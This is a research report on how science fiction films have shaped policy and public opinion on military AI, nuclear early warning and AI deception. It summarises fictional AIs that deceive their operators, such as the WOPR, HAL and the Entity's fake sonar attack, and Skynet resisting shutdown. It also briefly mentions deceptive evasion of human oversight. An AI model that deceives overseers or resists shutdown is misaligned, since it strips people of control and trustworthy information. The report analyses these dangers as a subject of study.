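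Reagan raised the film again on Wednesday, June 8, at a meeting with his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress about nuclear arms talks. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs the scene from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan put down his index cards, described the plot in detail, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to look into it and reported a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

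The White House log records a 44-minute meeting that morning with congressional leaders about the arms talks. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for the day covers the talks, a basketball team and a poll, but not the film. The screening and the meeting are documented, but the exact words spoken at the meeting are known only from the participants' memories.

Reagan's question, as Kaplan quotes it, was broad. "Something like this" could mean a stranger breaking into a military computer, or a computer showing commanders an attack that does not exist. Vessey's staff sent the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications and reasoned that other countries could do the same to the United States, so he answered the question about break-ins. An officer who had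 worked on the 1979 alarm could have answered the question about false attacks just as quickly, since test software had put one on the real screens less than four years before.

The result, on September 17, 1984, was National Security Decision Directive 145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. Its opening describes telecommunications and computers as "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access, and related forms of technical exploitation". According to the directive, foreign nations already used the technology for such exploitation extensively, and terrorists and criminals could use it too. Reagan ordered agencies to secure any system that handled classified information against "compromise or exploitation", and to protect other sensitive government information in proportion to the threat. He set up a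 steering group of senior officials and a committee under it, and made the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of these systems.

This policy would have made it harder for Lightman to get in, and an intruder is one possible cause of a false picture. But the directive does not address a warning system that misleads its operators without an intruder. Reagan did not tell NORAD to keep test data off live displays, or to show commanders which sensors had detected a reported missile. The nearest phrase is in a definition, where security includes measures "to ensure authenticity", which in context means protecting messages from an adversary. An authentic message from NORAD's own computer could still have reported 2,200 missiles because of a bad chip.

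The passage deleted from the public version just before paragraph 13 is more likely to concern foreign purchases of real estate than false alarms. An undated White House draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, has a paragraph at that point about such purchases that could threaten American communications. There was also less reason to add rules about false alarms by 1984, because NORAD had already changed its message formats and error checks after the incidents of 1980.

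In Congress, the directive led to a dispute about privacy. It gave the NSA, which the law barred from spying on Americans, a role in securing business and personal computers as well as government ones. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected and got a law passed that overrode that part of the directive. GAO discussed the directive in 1985 testimony as a federal information security issue.

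### How much the film caused

The case for the film's influence rests mainly on the order of events. Reagan saw it, asked a question nobody else in the meeting was asking, and got an alarming answer. Kaplan credits that question with prompting the memos and studies that led to the directive. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) adds that the film also influenced Congress. Lawmakers watched clips from it at hearings on computer crime, then passed an anti-hacking law that later developed into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

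However, papers from the summer of 1983 show that officials were also revising an existing policy. A CIA routing sheet dated September 7 is attached to an early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The sheet describes a working group that Ken de Graffenreid, of the National Security Council staff, convened to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, about eleven weeks after Vessey's reply, and worked from a draft that the NSA had prepared. The routing sheet does not mention the film or Reagan's question.

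This timing fits both Kaplan's story and a routine revision. The best sign of an outside push is a remark on the sheet that adding computers to the draft "significantly changes the scope" of the old policy. The film may explain that addition, but the NSA had its own reason to want computers included, because the draft would expand the agency's authority.

Concern about computer break-ins was much older than the film. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who headed the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, wrote a paper warning that anyone with the right skills could break into a network that many people used from unprotected places. Lasker and Parkes consulted Ware while writing the script. They worried that no military computer would accept outside calls, but he told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home on weekends.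 Ware's warning reached Reagan through the film. Latham, who answered the president's question about whether it was true, was a longtime friend of Ware and had already heard the warning from him.

David Kirby, who studies science in cinema, calls it the "WarGames effect" when experts advise on a frightening film because it may move the public or the government where their reports have not. Ware's role was less deliberate, since the writers came to him. Officials would probably have replaced the 1977 policy eventually without the film, but it plausibly changed how soon the problem reached the president and how seriously the departments took it once he had asked. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, doubts more generally that films influence policy.

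Weinberg rejects the larger claim that films shaped Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons. He told MEL Magazine that Reagan had formed those opinions well before the Camp David screenings, though he thought *WarGames* reinforced them. As a loyal former aide, Weinberg may want Reagan to look less impressionable, but the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* supports him on the dates. Reagan had felt deeply about the danger of nuclear weapons for years before he took office. In November 1981 he went through a simulated missile attack conference at the Pentagon, and in February 1982 he received a full briefing on the American war plan.

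The film's influence on human control is harder to find. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, told the magazine that the rules made after Reagan saw the film put more humans "in the loop", but NSDD-145 contains no such rule. Lasker's account suggests that the military influenced the film instead. When he and Parkes toured NORAD, its commander, General James Hartinger, said he loved the message they were putting in the film, that humans should stay in the loop. Hartinger complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out to speed things up, and mentioned that there had been some false alarms.

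### General Cotton and the WOPR

Four decades later, General Anthony Cotton, the head of American nuclear forces at US Strategic Command, used the film to reassure people. In October 2024 he told an intelligence conference that "AI will enhance our decision-making capabilities," but that it must never make the decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reported both statements, but some people on social media thought he wanted AI to decide on nuclear war.

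Cotton answered them on November 19 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024), he called the WOPR the AI machine "that everyone is scared about" and said, "We do not have a WOPR in STRATCOM headquarters," adding that there never would be one. In the same talk he argued for AI that sorts "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor", including intelligence from surveillance and reconnaissance. He wanted to give the president options in minutes, not hours.

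In the film, the WOPR first gives the people who still control the missiles a false picture of the world, and near the end it tries to launch the missiles without a human order. Cotton ruled out only the second danger. A system that sorts surveillance data for Strategic Command could not launch missiles, but it could give commanders a false picture. As with HAL, how reassuring Cotton's promise is depends on which part of the film a listener remembers.

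Cotton was aware of this. In the October speech, he called for research into cascading effects between AI models, unexpected behavior, and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Indirect integration fairly describes the problem at NORAD in the film. He also had a serious argument for using AI. If software processes the data faster, commanders have more time to think, and warnings are less likely to be missed because nobody read the data.

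### The pledges and their wording

Three days before Cotton's November talk, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the American summary of their meeting cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in a 2022 joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, wording close to Strategic Command's.

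Nine countries have nuclear weapons. In January 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz counted the United States, China, Britain and France among the countries that had publicly committed, to some degree, to human control over these weapons. Russia had made no such pledge. The existing commitments are political statements, not treaties, and they don't include inspections. The agreement between Biden and Xi was one line in a summary of a meeting they held two months before Biden left office.

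The difference in wording matters for intelligence because a government could keep the promise made in Peru while letting software do everything up to the decision. Software could detect the launch, judge who fired, estimate the damage and draft the options. Beringer has this kind of human control in the film. No machine can fire anything until the WOPR starts searching for launch codes, yet the world comes within minutes of war before then.

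The commitment on "informing" decisions is broader, but the pledges do not specify what it requires in practice. It could require a person to check all the data behind a warning, but AI is attractive to Strategic Command largely because there is too much data for people to read. It could mean only that a person reads the software's conclusion before it goes further, as the officers at NORAD do with their screens. A more demanding version would give that person evidence from outside the system, as the phone calls give Beringer, and enough time to use it.

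The list of options also influences the decision. In the film, Falken, who arrives from outside, suggests waiting out the attack. If software had drafted the president's options and listed only ways to strike back, a human would still have decided, but without being offered the best option.

Schwartz and Horowitz review the wider debate about AI in nuclear systems. Optimists expect AI to make early warning more accurate. The computer failures of 1979 and 1980 give them some support, since those computers were simple and better software might have noticed that the sensors disagreed. Pessimists warn that, because of automation bias, the next officer in Petrov's position may simply trust the machine. Systems based on machine learning are also hard to inspect, they argue, and there is very little real data on nuclear war to train them on. Machines can also act faster than people can correct them,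 and a nuclear strike could not be undone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, although the market recovered.

These objections all concern error. A promise to keep a human in charge offers even less protection against a system that misleads on purpose, and Kenneth Payne's simulations of nuclear crises with language models make that possibility less remote.

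### Why a government might want a machine to decide

The pledges assume that giving a machine control would be bad for everyone, including the government that did it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a government could gain from it. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens Britain with a nuclear attack if it comes to Estonia's aid. Britain could strike back, so carrying out the threat would be disastrous for Russia, and British leaders may reasonably expect Russian leaders to hold back at the last moment. A computer would not hold back unless somebody had programmed it to, so the threat is easier to believe if Russia has given a computer control of the launch.

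They compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve. That makes a crash more likely, which is why the other driver has to swerve if he sees it happen.

To test the idea, they put the Estonian scenario to members of the British Parliament and to two samples of the British public. Some respondents read about a threat that relied on automation and others about one that did not. Automated threats could be more credible and make respondents more willing to back down, although the researchers call the evidence across the three studies "somewhat inconsistent". The experiment is better evidence that automation might tempt a leader than that it would work, because answering a survey about an imaginary crisis is very different from being in a real one, and respondents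 did not face a government that might be lying about its machine.

Part of this has a real precedent. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which may still be active in some form. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, and then tested whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to a junior officer in a bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. Because a person made the final decision, the system might satisfy a loosely worded pledge of human control. But that officer would have relied on a machine to determine that the country was under attack and its government gone, with little chance of checking either.

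A fully automated version would also remove the officer, who might recognize a false alarm as Petrov did. Kimball counts four malfunctions of the American warning system from November 1979 into 1980. A computer programmed to launch whenever that system indicated an attack could have started a war by mistake on any of those four occasions. This danger is part of what makes the threat credible, and the government making the threat would also face it for as long as the system was on.

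Such a government also has a reason to lie. It could announce that a computer controls its missiles while secretly keeping an officer in charge, gaining the credibility without taking all of the risk. A government that has promised human control could secretly give control to a computer. Rivals would find either lie hard to detect, because launch software that waits for a human order can look the same from outside as software that does not.

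## The Terminator and killer robots: what science fiction does to opinion

Reagan was one unusually powerful viewer. Researchers have used surveys, experiments and group interviews to study how films about dangerous machines affect other people's opinions. Much of this work concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Human Rights Watch argued in a 2012 report that such weapons would violate international law, and called for a treaty to ban them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began the following spring, and many people associate its name for these weapons with the *Terminator* films.

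Opponents of the campaign thought the name was manipulative. Gregory McNeal, writing in Forbes, accused Human Rights Watch of "using scare tactics" to simplify a legally, morally and technically difficult subject. This charge implies that films have made people afraid of armed machines and that the words "killer robots" bring the fear back. Researchers can test the effect of the words fairly easily, but the effect of the films is much harder to test because hardly anyone has grown up without them.

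### What Skynet does

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), an American defense computer called Skynet has started a nuclear war and built robots to hunt the survivors. In *Terminator 2* (1991), we learn that the government took people out of strategic defense and gave Skynet control. When Skynet became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. It then fired missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies at home. Skynet could launch without a commander's approval, so unlike HAL and the WOPR, it did not have to give anyone a false picture.

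The series does contain deception. Its robots can imitate human voices, and in *Terminator 2* one of them answers the phone as the foster mother of John Connor, the boy it has come to kill. Another robot, protecting John, exposes the impostor by asking about the family dog under a wrong name, and the impostor replies that the dog is fine. In *Terminator 3* (2003), a virus spreads through American military networks and a general activates Skynet to destroy it, unaware that Skynet is the virus. His mistake serves the machine's goal, and it is the closest the series comes to a misleading intelligence assessment.

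The label "killer robots" brings to mind the shooting in the Terminator films, though, rather than the impersonations or the virus. Most researchers have asked people about weapons, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether people expect AI to be honest.

### Does the label frighten people?

The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested McNeal's charge in 2013 with a survey of 1,000 US citizens, which she described on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. A question about handing targeting decisions to machines used dry military language for half the respondents and mentioned "lethal robots" for the other half. A second question used "autonomous weapons" for one half and "killer robots" for the other. The wording made almost no difference. Nearly 40% strongly opposed the weapons, and a majority supported a campaign for a ban whether or not its name included "killer robots".

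With 500 people in each half, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about six percentage points, so the survey rules out a large effect of the label but not a small one.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a more ambitious experiment in 2018 and summarized it for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If a reminder of science fiction makes people more hostile to the weapons, the first half should have been more hostile. Young and Carpenter also compared the two labels again.

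Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first. This held only for the most devoted fans. The summary in Good Authority calls the effect among them strong but gives no figure.

The labels and the order of the questions were randomly assigned, so differences between those groups would show an effect of the label or of being reminded of films. Fans, however, chose to watch science fiction, and they may differ from other people in many other ways that affect their views on weapons, so the films need not be the reason for their opinions. Fans who answered the film questions first were more hostile than fans who answered them later. This result is more telling because the order was random for fans too, and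 it suggests that the films do contribute to their opinions. But the evidence is thin. If fans made up a tenth of the sample, only about 50 would have answered in each order, and chance could then produce a gap of 20 points.

The results for everyone else can also be interpreted in more than one way. The phrase "autonomous weapons" may already make people think of the Terminator, in which case "killer robots" adds nothing. Ticking films off a list is also a much weaker experience than watching one. Young and Carpenter showed that a brief reminder has little effect on most people, which leaves open what effect decades of films have had.

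People probably fear killer robots for good reasons of their own, rather than because of science fiction. In open-ended answers, few respondents mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical objections. This is weak evidence, because people often do not know where their opinions come from. The pattern of answers in the 2013 survey is stronger evidence. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition was highest among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military. If the fear came mainly from mistaking films for reality, the best-informed people should share it least.

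Fear of killer robots could also have made the films popular. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, pointed out that American television and film show many kinds of lethal robot, and not all of the stories end in an uprising. She asked why the uprising had become so prominent in politics, and suspected that people were already worried about machines that kill.

Both experiments test the first of the four links, from a depiction to a belief, but they measure the belief that autonomous weapons are a bad idea, which a respondent could hold while thinking AI is perfectly honest.

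### What the campaigners wanted from the films

A film can also affect politics by supplying the ideas that people use to argue about a policy, whichever side they take. Scholars call accounts of this kind constitutive theories. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016) develops these theories with evidence from interviews with leading campaigners and observation at campaign events. Its references include two pieces by the campaigner Mary Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

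Carpenter had already reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that, from her conversations with campaigners, the label seemed to be meant mainly for the media, and that journalists had responded to it. One reader of the blog worried about the opposite of what McNeal feared, that a comic-book name would make a serious subject look silly, but the survey found no sign of that either. The films may therefore have helped put autonomous weapons in the news without making people more or less hostile to them. That influence lies outside the four links because it affects which dangers people discuss, not what they believe about them.

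Science fiction could still matter for intelligence. If films draw attention to armed robots, software that interprets satellite photographs gets less scrutiny. The campaign against killer robots has since broadened its argument. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) quotes the campaign's 2024 warning about remote weapons that reduce their targets "to data points". That complaint applies as much to the software that processes the data as to the weapon.

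### The dispute over how to ask

Carpenter's surveys also led to an argument about what an opinion poll can establish. The Martens clause, from the Hague Convention of 1899, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" in cases the laws of war don't cover. Human Rights Watch had cited the clause against autonomous weapons, and Carpenter's finding that most Americans opposed them seemed to support that argument.

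Michael Horowitz repeated a version of her question. Among respondents given no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was higher among respondents who were told that the weapons would protect American troops or that they were more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

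Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that he had asked leading questions. None of his scenarios had the weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians, although people in her survey had raised such fears unprompted. She also argued that conscience is about what people think is right, so telling them in an experiment that a weapon is necessary and effective measures how far they will set their conscience aside.

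Horowitz answered that he wanted to know whether people would still oppose autonomous weapons after hearing the arguments that politicians are likely to make, and that he had never claimed to measure conscience. Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons by default, so he had left out scenarios in which they performed worse. He added that her plain question was not neutral either, since a person who dislikes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones.

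Their results are compatible. Most people with an opinion started out opposed, but many had not thought about the subject enough to be firmly opposed. If a sentence about protecting troops can change someone's answer, an urgent briefing in a real crisis could probably influence them more than a half-remembered film. This is a reason to doubt that general beliefs about AI, whatever their source, have much effect on a particular decision. But Horowitz measured approval of a weapon, and people may be less willing to change their minds about whether a source is honest.

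Other researchers have found further problems with such questions. Nylen and Carpenter suggest that answering a poll about a practice such as targeted killing can itself weaken a person's sense that the practice is wrong. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) notes that most experiments have used American respondents and that many scenarios involved "terrorist" targets, which may have raised approval. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous* (2015) warns against questions that stir up moral emotions or describe robots as if they were human. The last warning complicates research on AI honesty, because a natural question such as "Would an AI lie to you?" invites people to imagine something like HAL.

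### Why fans of science fiction may like AI more

Surveys on AI in general mostly find that science fiction fans are less afraid of it than other people, which suggests that the genre does not simply make people fear AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a nationally representative panel of Americans more than once in 2020. Science fiction viewers tended to favor AI more. Whether viewing predicted a change in their support between the surveys depended on other habits, such as how closely they followed technology news. People who followed such news became more supportive. The researchers think that favorable news may help viewers take an optimistic message from films or discount a frightening one. About 55% of the news coverage in the period presented AI as a source of social progress,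 and 33% as a danger that could get out of control.

The same pattern appears for technologies that do not exist yet. In a survey of 1,015 Americans in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more willing to support uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Many stories about both are menacing, but even a frightening film can make a technology look possible and exciting.

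Fans who welcome AI may still object to autonomous weapons, as Young and Carpenter found, because a person can consistently want AI in hospitals but not in missiles. Films may have little to do with either attitude.

An invented example shows how easily watching science fiction can correlate with favoring AI even if films change nobody's mind. Suppose that 300 people in a town of 1,000 are technology enthusiasts. Of these, 40% watch a lot of science fiction and 80% favor AI. Of the other 700, 10% watch a lot and 40% favor AI. Suppose also that within each group, heavy and light viewers are equally likely to favor AI.

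The town then has 190 heavy viewers, 120 of them enthusiasts, and 124 of the 190 (65%) favor AI. Among the 810 light viewers, 396 (49%) favor AI. A pollster would find a gap of 16 points, even though the films had no effect on opinion. The same mechanism could also make films appear to cause fear when they don't, for instance if anxious people liked to watch disasters.

Researchers try to correct for such differences by comparing people who share traits such as age, sex and education, but this works only for traits that the survey measured well. Questioning the same people twice, as Brewer and colleagues did, is better because it shows whether viewers' opinions changed. But enthusiasts might also warm to AI faster than others for reasons unrelated to films. The most reliable method is to assign the films at random.

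### Experiments with films and images

Markus Appel and his colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoids. Participants with a clearer understanding tended to associate such robots more closely with themselves, and those who did so tended to be more open to them. Because assignment was random, the film probably caused the change in understanding, but the later steps are correlations and are open to the same doubts as a survey. The evidence that the film changed understanding is good, but it concerns beliefs about what a humanoid robot is, and results from a single robot film may not reveal much about the effects of films in which a computer betrays its crew.

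In an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, which Brewer and colleagues describe, participants saw pictures of either threatening AI from films, including Skynet and the robot villain Ultron, or benign helper robots. They also read either that AI brings social progress or that it opens a Pandora's box. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw the threatening images with the warning, and highest among those who saw the helper robots with the hopeful text. A picture from a film seems to affect opinion most when it comes with an argument about how to interpret it. Young and Carpenter's experiment used the label without an argument, which may be why the label had so little effect.

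Obozintsev, in a University of Delaware thesis, also found modest effects. Participants who read about both the promise and the dangers of AI felt more positive emotions, but the descriptions had no other discernible effect on their opinions. When people explained AI in their own words, though, they drew on threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment. Films can shape how people picture AI even if they don't determine whether people support it.

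These experiments measured general attitudes to AI or robots. None of them put people in a situation where they had to decide whether to believe a machine. Research on dystopian fiction gives a reason not to assume that stories about deceptive machines would make people less likely to believe one. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their political trust, even though stories in this genre, such as *The Hunger Games*, are full of rulers who oppress and deceive. A film about a lying computer might likewise make viewers more willing to switch computers off, for example, without making them doubt what a computer reports.

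### What audiences take to be realistic

A viewer who thinks HAL is pure fantasy has little reason to draw conclusions about real software from the character. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, therefore asked how realistic people found AI on screen. They began with focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001* and other films and discussed whether fear of an apocalypse was justified. The researchers used those conversations to write a survey, which 1,222 Americans answered in spring 2020.

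Most respondents were optimistic about AI, and about a third were unsure. Most thought it could replace human jobs, but few thought it could feel emotion. People who considered AI in entertainment realistic were more likely to imagine AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or carries out surveillance. This association could be causal in either direction, since a person who already expects a robot apocalypse will naturally find *The Terminator* realistic.

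The study bears on the first link, and it is a little closer to this report's question than a poll on weapons is, because it measured what people think AI can do. Its five groups of questions covered knowledge of AI, its future, particular films and games, whether AI has a body or a gender, and emotional bonds with it, but none was about honesty.

The second link, from a belief about AI to trust in a particular assessment, may fail because people don't always recognize AI. In one earlier poll that Nader and colleagues review, 63% of Americans knew that robots use AI, but only 38% thought that computer vision does. In another, most people recognized AI in virtual assistants and driverless cars but not in Google Search or Netflix recommendations. An intelligence tool that picks out ships in photographs is much more like a search engine than a robot, so people who distrust AI may not think of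 the tool as AI.

### Twenty people in Britain

For *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (2024), Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues asked 20 members of the British public, aged 18 to 70, about AI in the military. They held four online focus groups in May 2022, each lasting about an hour.

The participants thought films had influenced them. One said that people "get our opinions from what we get in films" and from books. Another could not tell whether some of the military technology they had heard of was real or came from a film. A third described the scenario "you have in your head", in which AI takes over the world and humans have to fight back. These remarks show that people have films in mind when they think about military AI, but not how different their opinions would be without the films, which the speakers could not know either.

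Most of the fears were about error. One participant imagined a false warning that would start a nuclear war "based on a machine", and others worried about biased programmers or designers who had not thought of every possibility. Someone hoped that AI would not "go rogue", which could include lying, but the discussion was about machines acting without permission. Several people described AI as something that does what humans tell it. On that view, a machine can be wrong or its makers dishonest, but it cannot have its own reason to lie.

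Participants were much more suspicious of people. They expected the media to exaggerate, and some thought the public would learn what the military was doing only through leaks. Some also accepted the secrecy, because an enemy could exploit whatever the public knew. The researchers distinguish trust in the system from trust in the organization that runs it, and participants raised questions of honesty mainly about organizations. If a government published an AI-supplied assessment to justify a military strike, people like these would probably ask whether the government was lying before they asked whether the software was.

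Participants were comfortable with AI that gathers and analyzes data, as long as a human made the important decisions. They saw early warning of a missile attack as an acceptable use, though one added that the warning had to be correct. Twenty volunteers cannot represent Britain, and they spoke six months before the release of ChatGPT gave many people their first long conversation with an AI. The study is useful for the variety of its answers, which cover the first two links, but it doesn't reliably show how common each answer is.

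### Military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyzed a much larger and more recent survey of how far people accept AI in military work. In January 2026, 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries rated six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

Two of the six uses resemble intelligence work: analyzing satellite images to find enemy supply routes and identifying possible targets for air strikes. The other four are recommending evacuation routes, disrupting enemy communications with drones, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defense system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. People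 preferred uses that do not kill, and among the lethal uses they preferred those that leave more to humans.

Jungherr and colleagues then looked at which attitudes predicted support for the six uses taken together. Belief that AI benefits society was by far the strongest predictor, with each one-point increase associated with a 0.45-point rise in support. Readiness to use military force came next, at 0.17. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to overall support, at −0.01, although it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system. People seem to judge most military AI by their view of AI in general, and to apply the principled objection only to fully autonomous weapons.

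The researchers had expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive, but those people were slightly more supportive, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Perhaps they think their country must get a dangerous technology before its rivals do. Or people who call AI risky may simply consider it important. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they cannot tell these explanations apart. But the result casts doubt on the idea that frightening people about AI will turn them against its military use, which McNeal assumed and some campaigners may have hoped. A viewer who leaves *The Terminator* convinced that AI is powerful and dangerous could come to oppose a military AI program or to support it.

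This survey is about the closest the opinion research comes to the second link. It connects general beliefs about AI with acceptance of particular uses, including the analysis of images. It did not measure how much of the AI's output people would believe, and accepting a use of AI is different from trusting the results. Someone may think it appropriate for the military to search satellite photographs with AI and still want a human analyst to look at them before anyone bombs a supply route.

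### The missing question about deceit

None of these studies was designed to measure whether people believe that an AI would deceive them, though some came close. Jungherr and colleagues included in their list of risks that AI will help political parties manipulate voters, but there the party does the deceiving and the AI is its tool. The British focus groups tended to see the matter the same way. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* covers American surveys from 2024 and 2025 that asked about the credibility of AI research and the people who do it, not of AI itself. Respondents worried most about unintended consequences. An experiment on autonomous weapons with 999 Americans considered accidents, the lack of anyone to hold responsible, and the indignity of being killed by a machine as objections, but not the possibility that a weapon would mislead its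 own side.

The omission is understandable in research on weapons, since a robot can be dangerous without lying. It matters more for machine-supplied intelligence, because a system's good track record is weaker evidence that it won't lie than that it won't make mistakes.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could show one group the scenes in which HAL reports a faulty part and denies knowing how Poole died, a second group the scene in which it refuses to open the pod bay doors, and a third group a film without computers. Some days later, they could ask everyone how often an AI is likely to be mistaken and, as a separate question, how often it is likely to mislead on purpose. Participants could then read an assessment of a suspect ship, attributed to software for half of them and to a human analyst for the rest. If the scenes of lying lowered trust only in the assessment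 attributed to software, and did so by leading people to expect more deceit, that would be evidence for the first two links together.

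## Two stories of 2023: President Biden's film and the drone test that never took place

Researchers cannot randomly assign films to senior officials, so much of the evidence on how fiction affects them is anecdotal. Two such anecdotes spread widely in 2023. In June, news outlets reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation, but the Air Force had run no such simulation. In November, they reported that a Tom Cruise film had made President Joe Biden more worried about AI, though the film probably had little to do with his policy.

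### The Entity

*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* opens aboard a Russian submarine, the Sevastopol, where an AI called the Entity fakes an attack. The sonar shows an enemy submarine and then an incoming torpedo, so the captain fires back. The enemy submarine and its torpedo, which never existed, vanish from the screens, and the captain's torpedo turns around and sinks the Sevastopol.

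The submarine carries the Entity's original source code, which people could use to control or destroy the Entity, so the sinking serves its goal. The sonar picture is therefore a deception rather than an error. The scene is closer to the problem of machine-supplied intelligence than anything HAL or the WOPR does, because a commander believes a false report and fires a weapon.

Intelligence agencies in the film have the same problem on a larger scale. The Entity has entered their networks and can alter data, so they can no longer tell which files are genuine. Rows of clerks copy records onto paper with typewriters, which protects the records from later tampering but preserves any changes the Entity has already made. The Entity also erases a man from airport surveillance pictures and imitates a colleague's voice over the radio to send the hero the wrong way.

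In the 2025 sequel, *The Final Reckoning*, the Entity seizes one country's nuclear weapons after another. The American president's advisers press her to strike the other nuclear powers before it seizes the American arsenal too, but she takes that arsenal offline instead. The sequel is more about who controls the weapons than about false reports. It came out more than a year and a half after Biden signed his executive order on AI, so only the first film could have influenced him.

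### What Bruce Reed said

The Associated Press story *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), published on the day of the signing, October 30, reported that Biden had relaxed one weekend at Camp David by watching *Dead Reckoning*. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with him and told Boak and O'Brien that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

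Reed did not claim that the film started Biden's concern or led to the order. The only plot detail in the story is that the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew, and Reed did not mention the false sonar picture. The film may have left Biden worried about machines that kill people, machines that deceive them, or both.

Reed said Biden had also been alarmed by seeing fake AI images of himself and his dog, and by hearing voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into an entire fake conversation. According to Boak and O'Brien, Biden made labeling AI-generated material a priority because of the possibility of false images and sounds. He also worried about older people getting calls from scammers who sounded like their relatives.

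Biden's science advisers and his cabinet had also each discussed AI at two meetings, and he had questioned technology executives about what it could do. In June he met civil society advocates at a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed. On the Thursday before the signing, a meeting to finalize the order was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

### What the order required

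*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) mentions deception by AI in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a large, general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One of the three examples is a model that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

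Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, this requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The tests were to follow guidance that a federal standards institute had not yet written. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence events, and self-replication. This interim list did not include deception, although the definition of such models mentioned it.

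The order also required the Commerce Department to study ways of labeling AI-generated images, sound and text and tracing their origin, and it called for guidance on authenticating the government's own digital content. These provisions address people who use AI to deceive others. They would help someone check whether a video of the president was genuine, but not whether an honestly labeled AI summary was accurate.

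The order required the Pentagon to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix weaknesses in national security software. It left the wider question of military and intelligence AI to a separate memorandum, which officials had to propose within 270 days. The order itself offered little guidance for an analyst using AI to assess a suspect ship.

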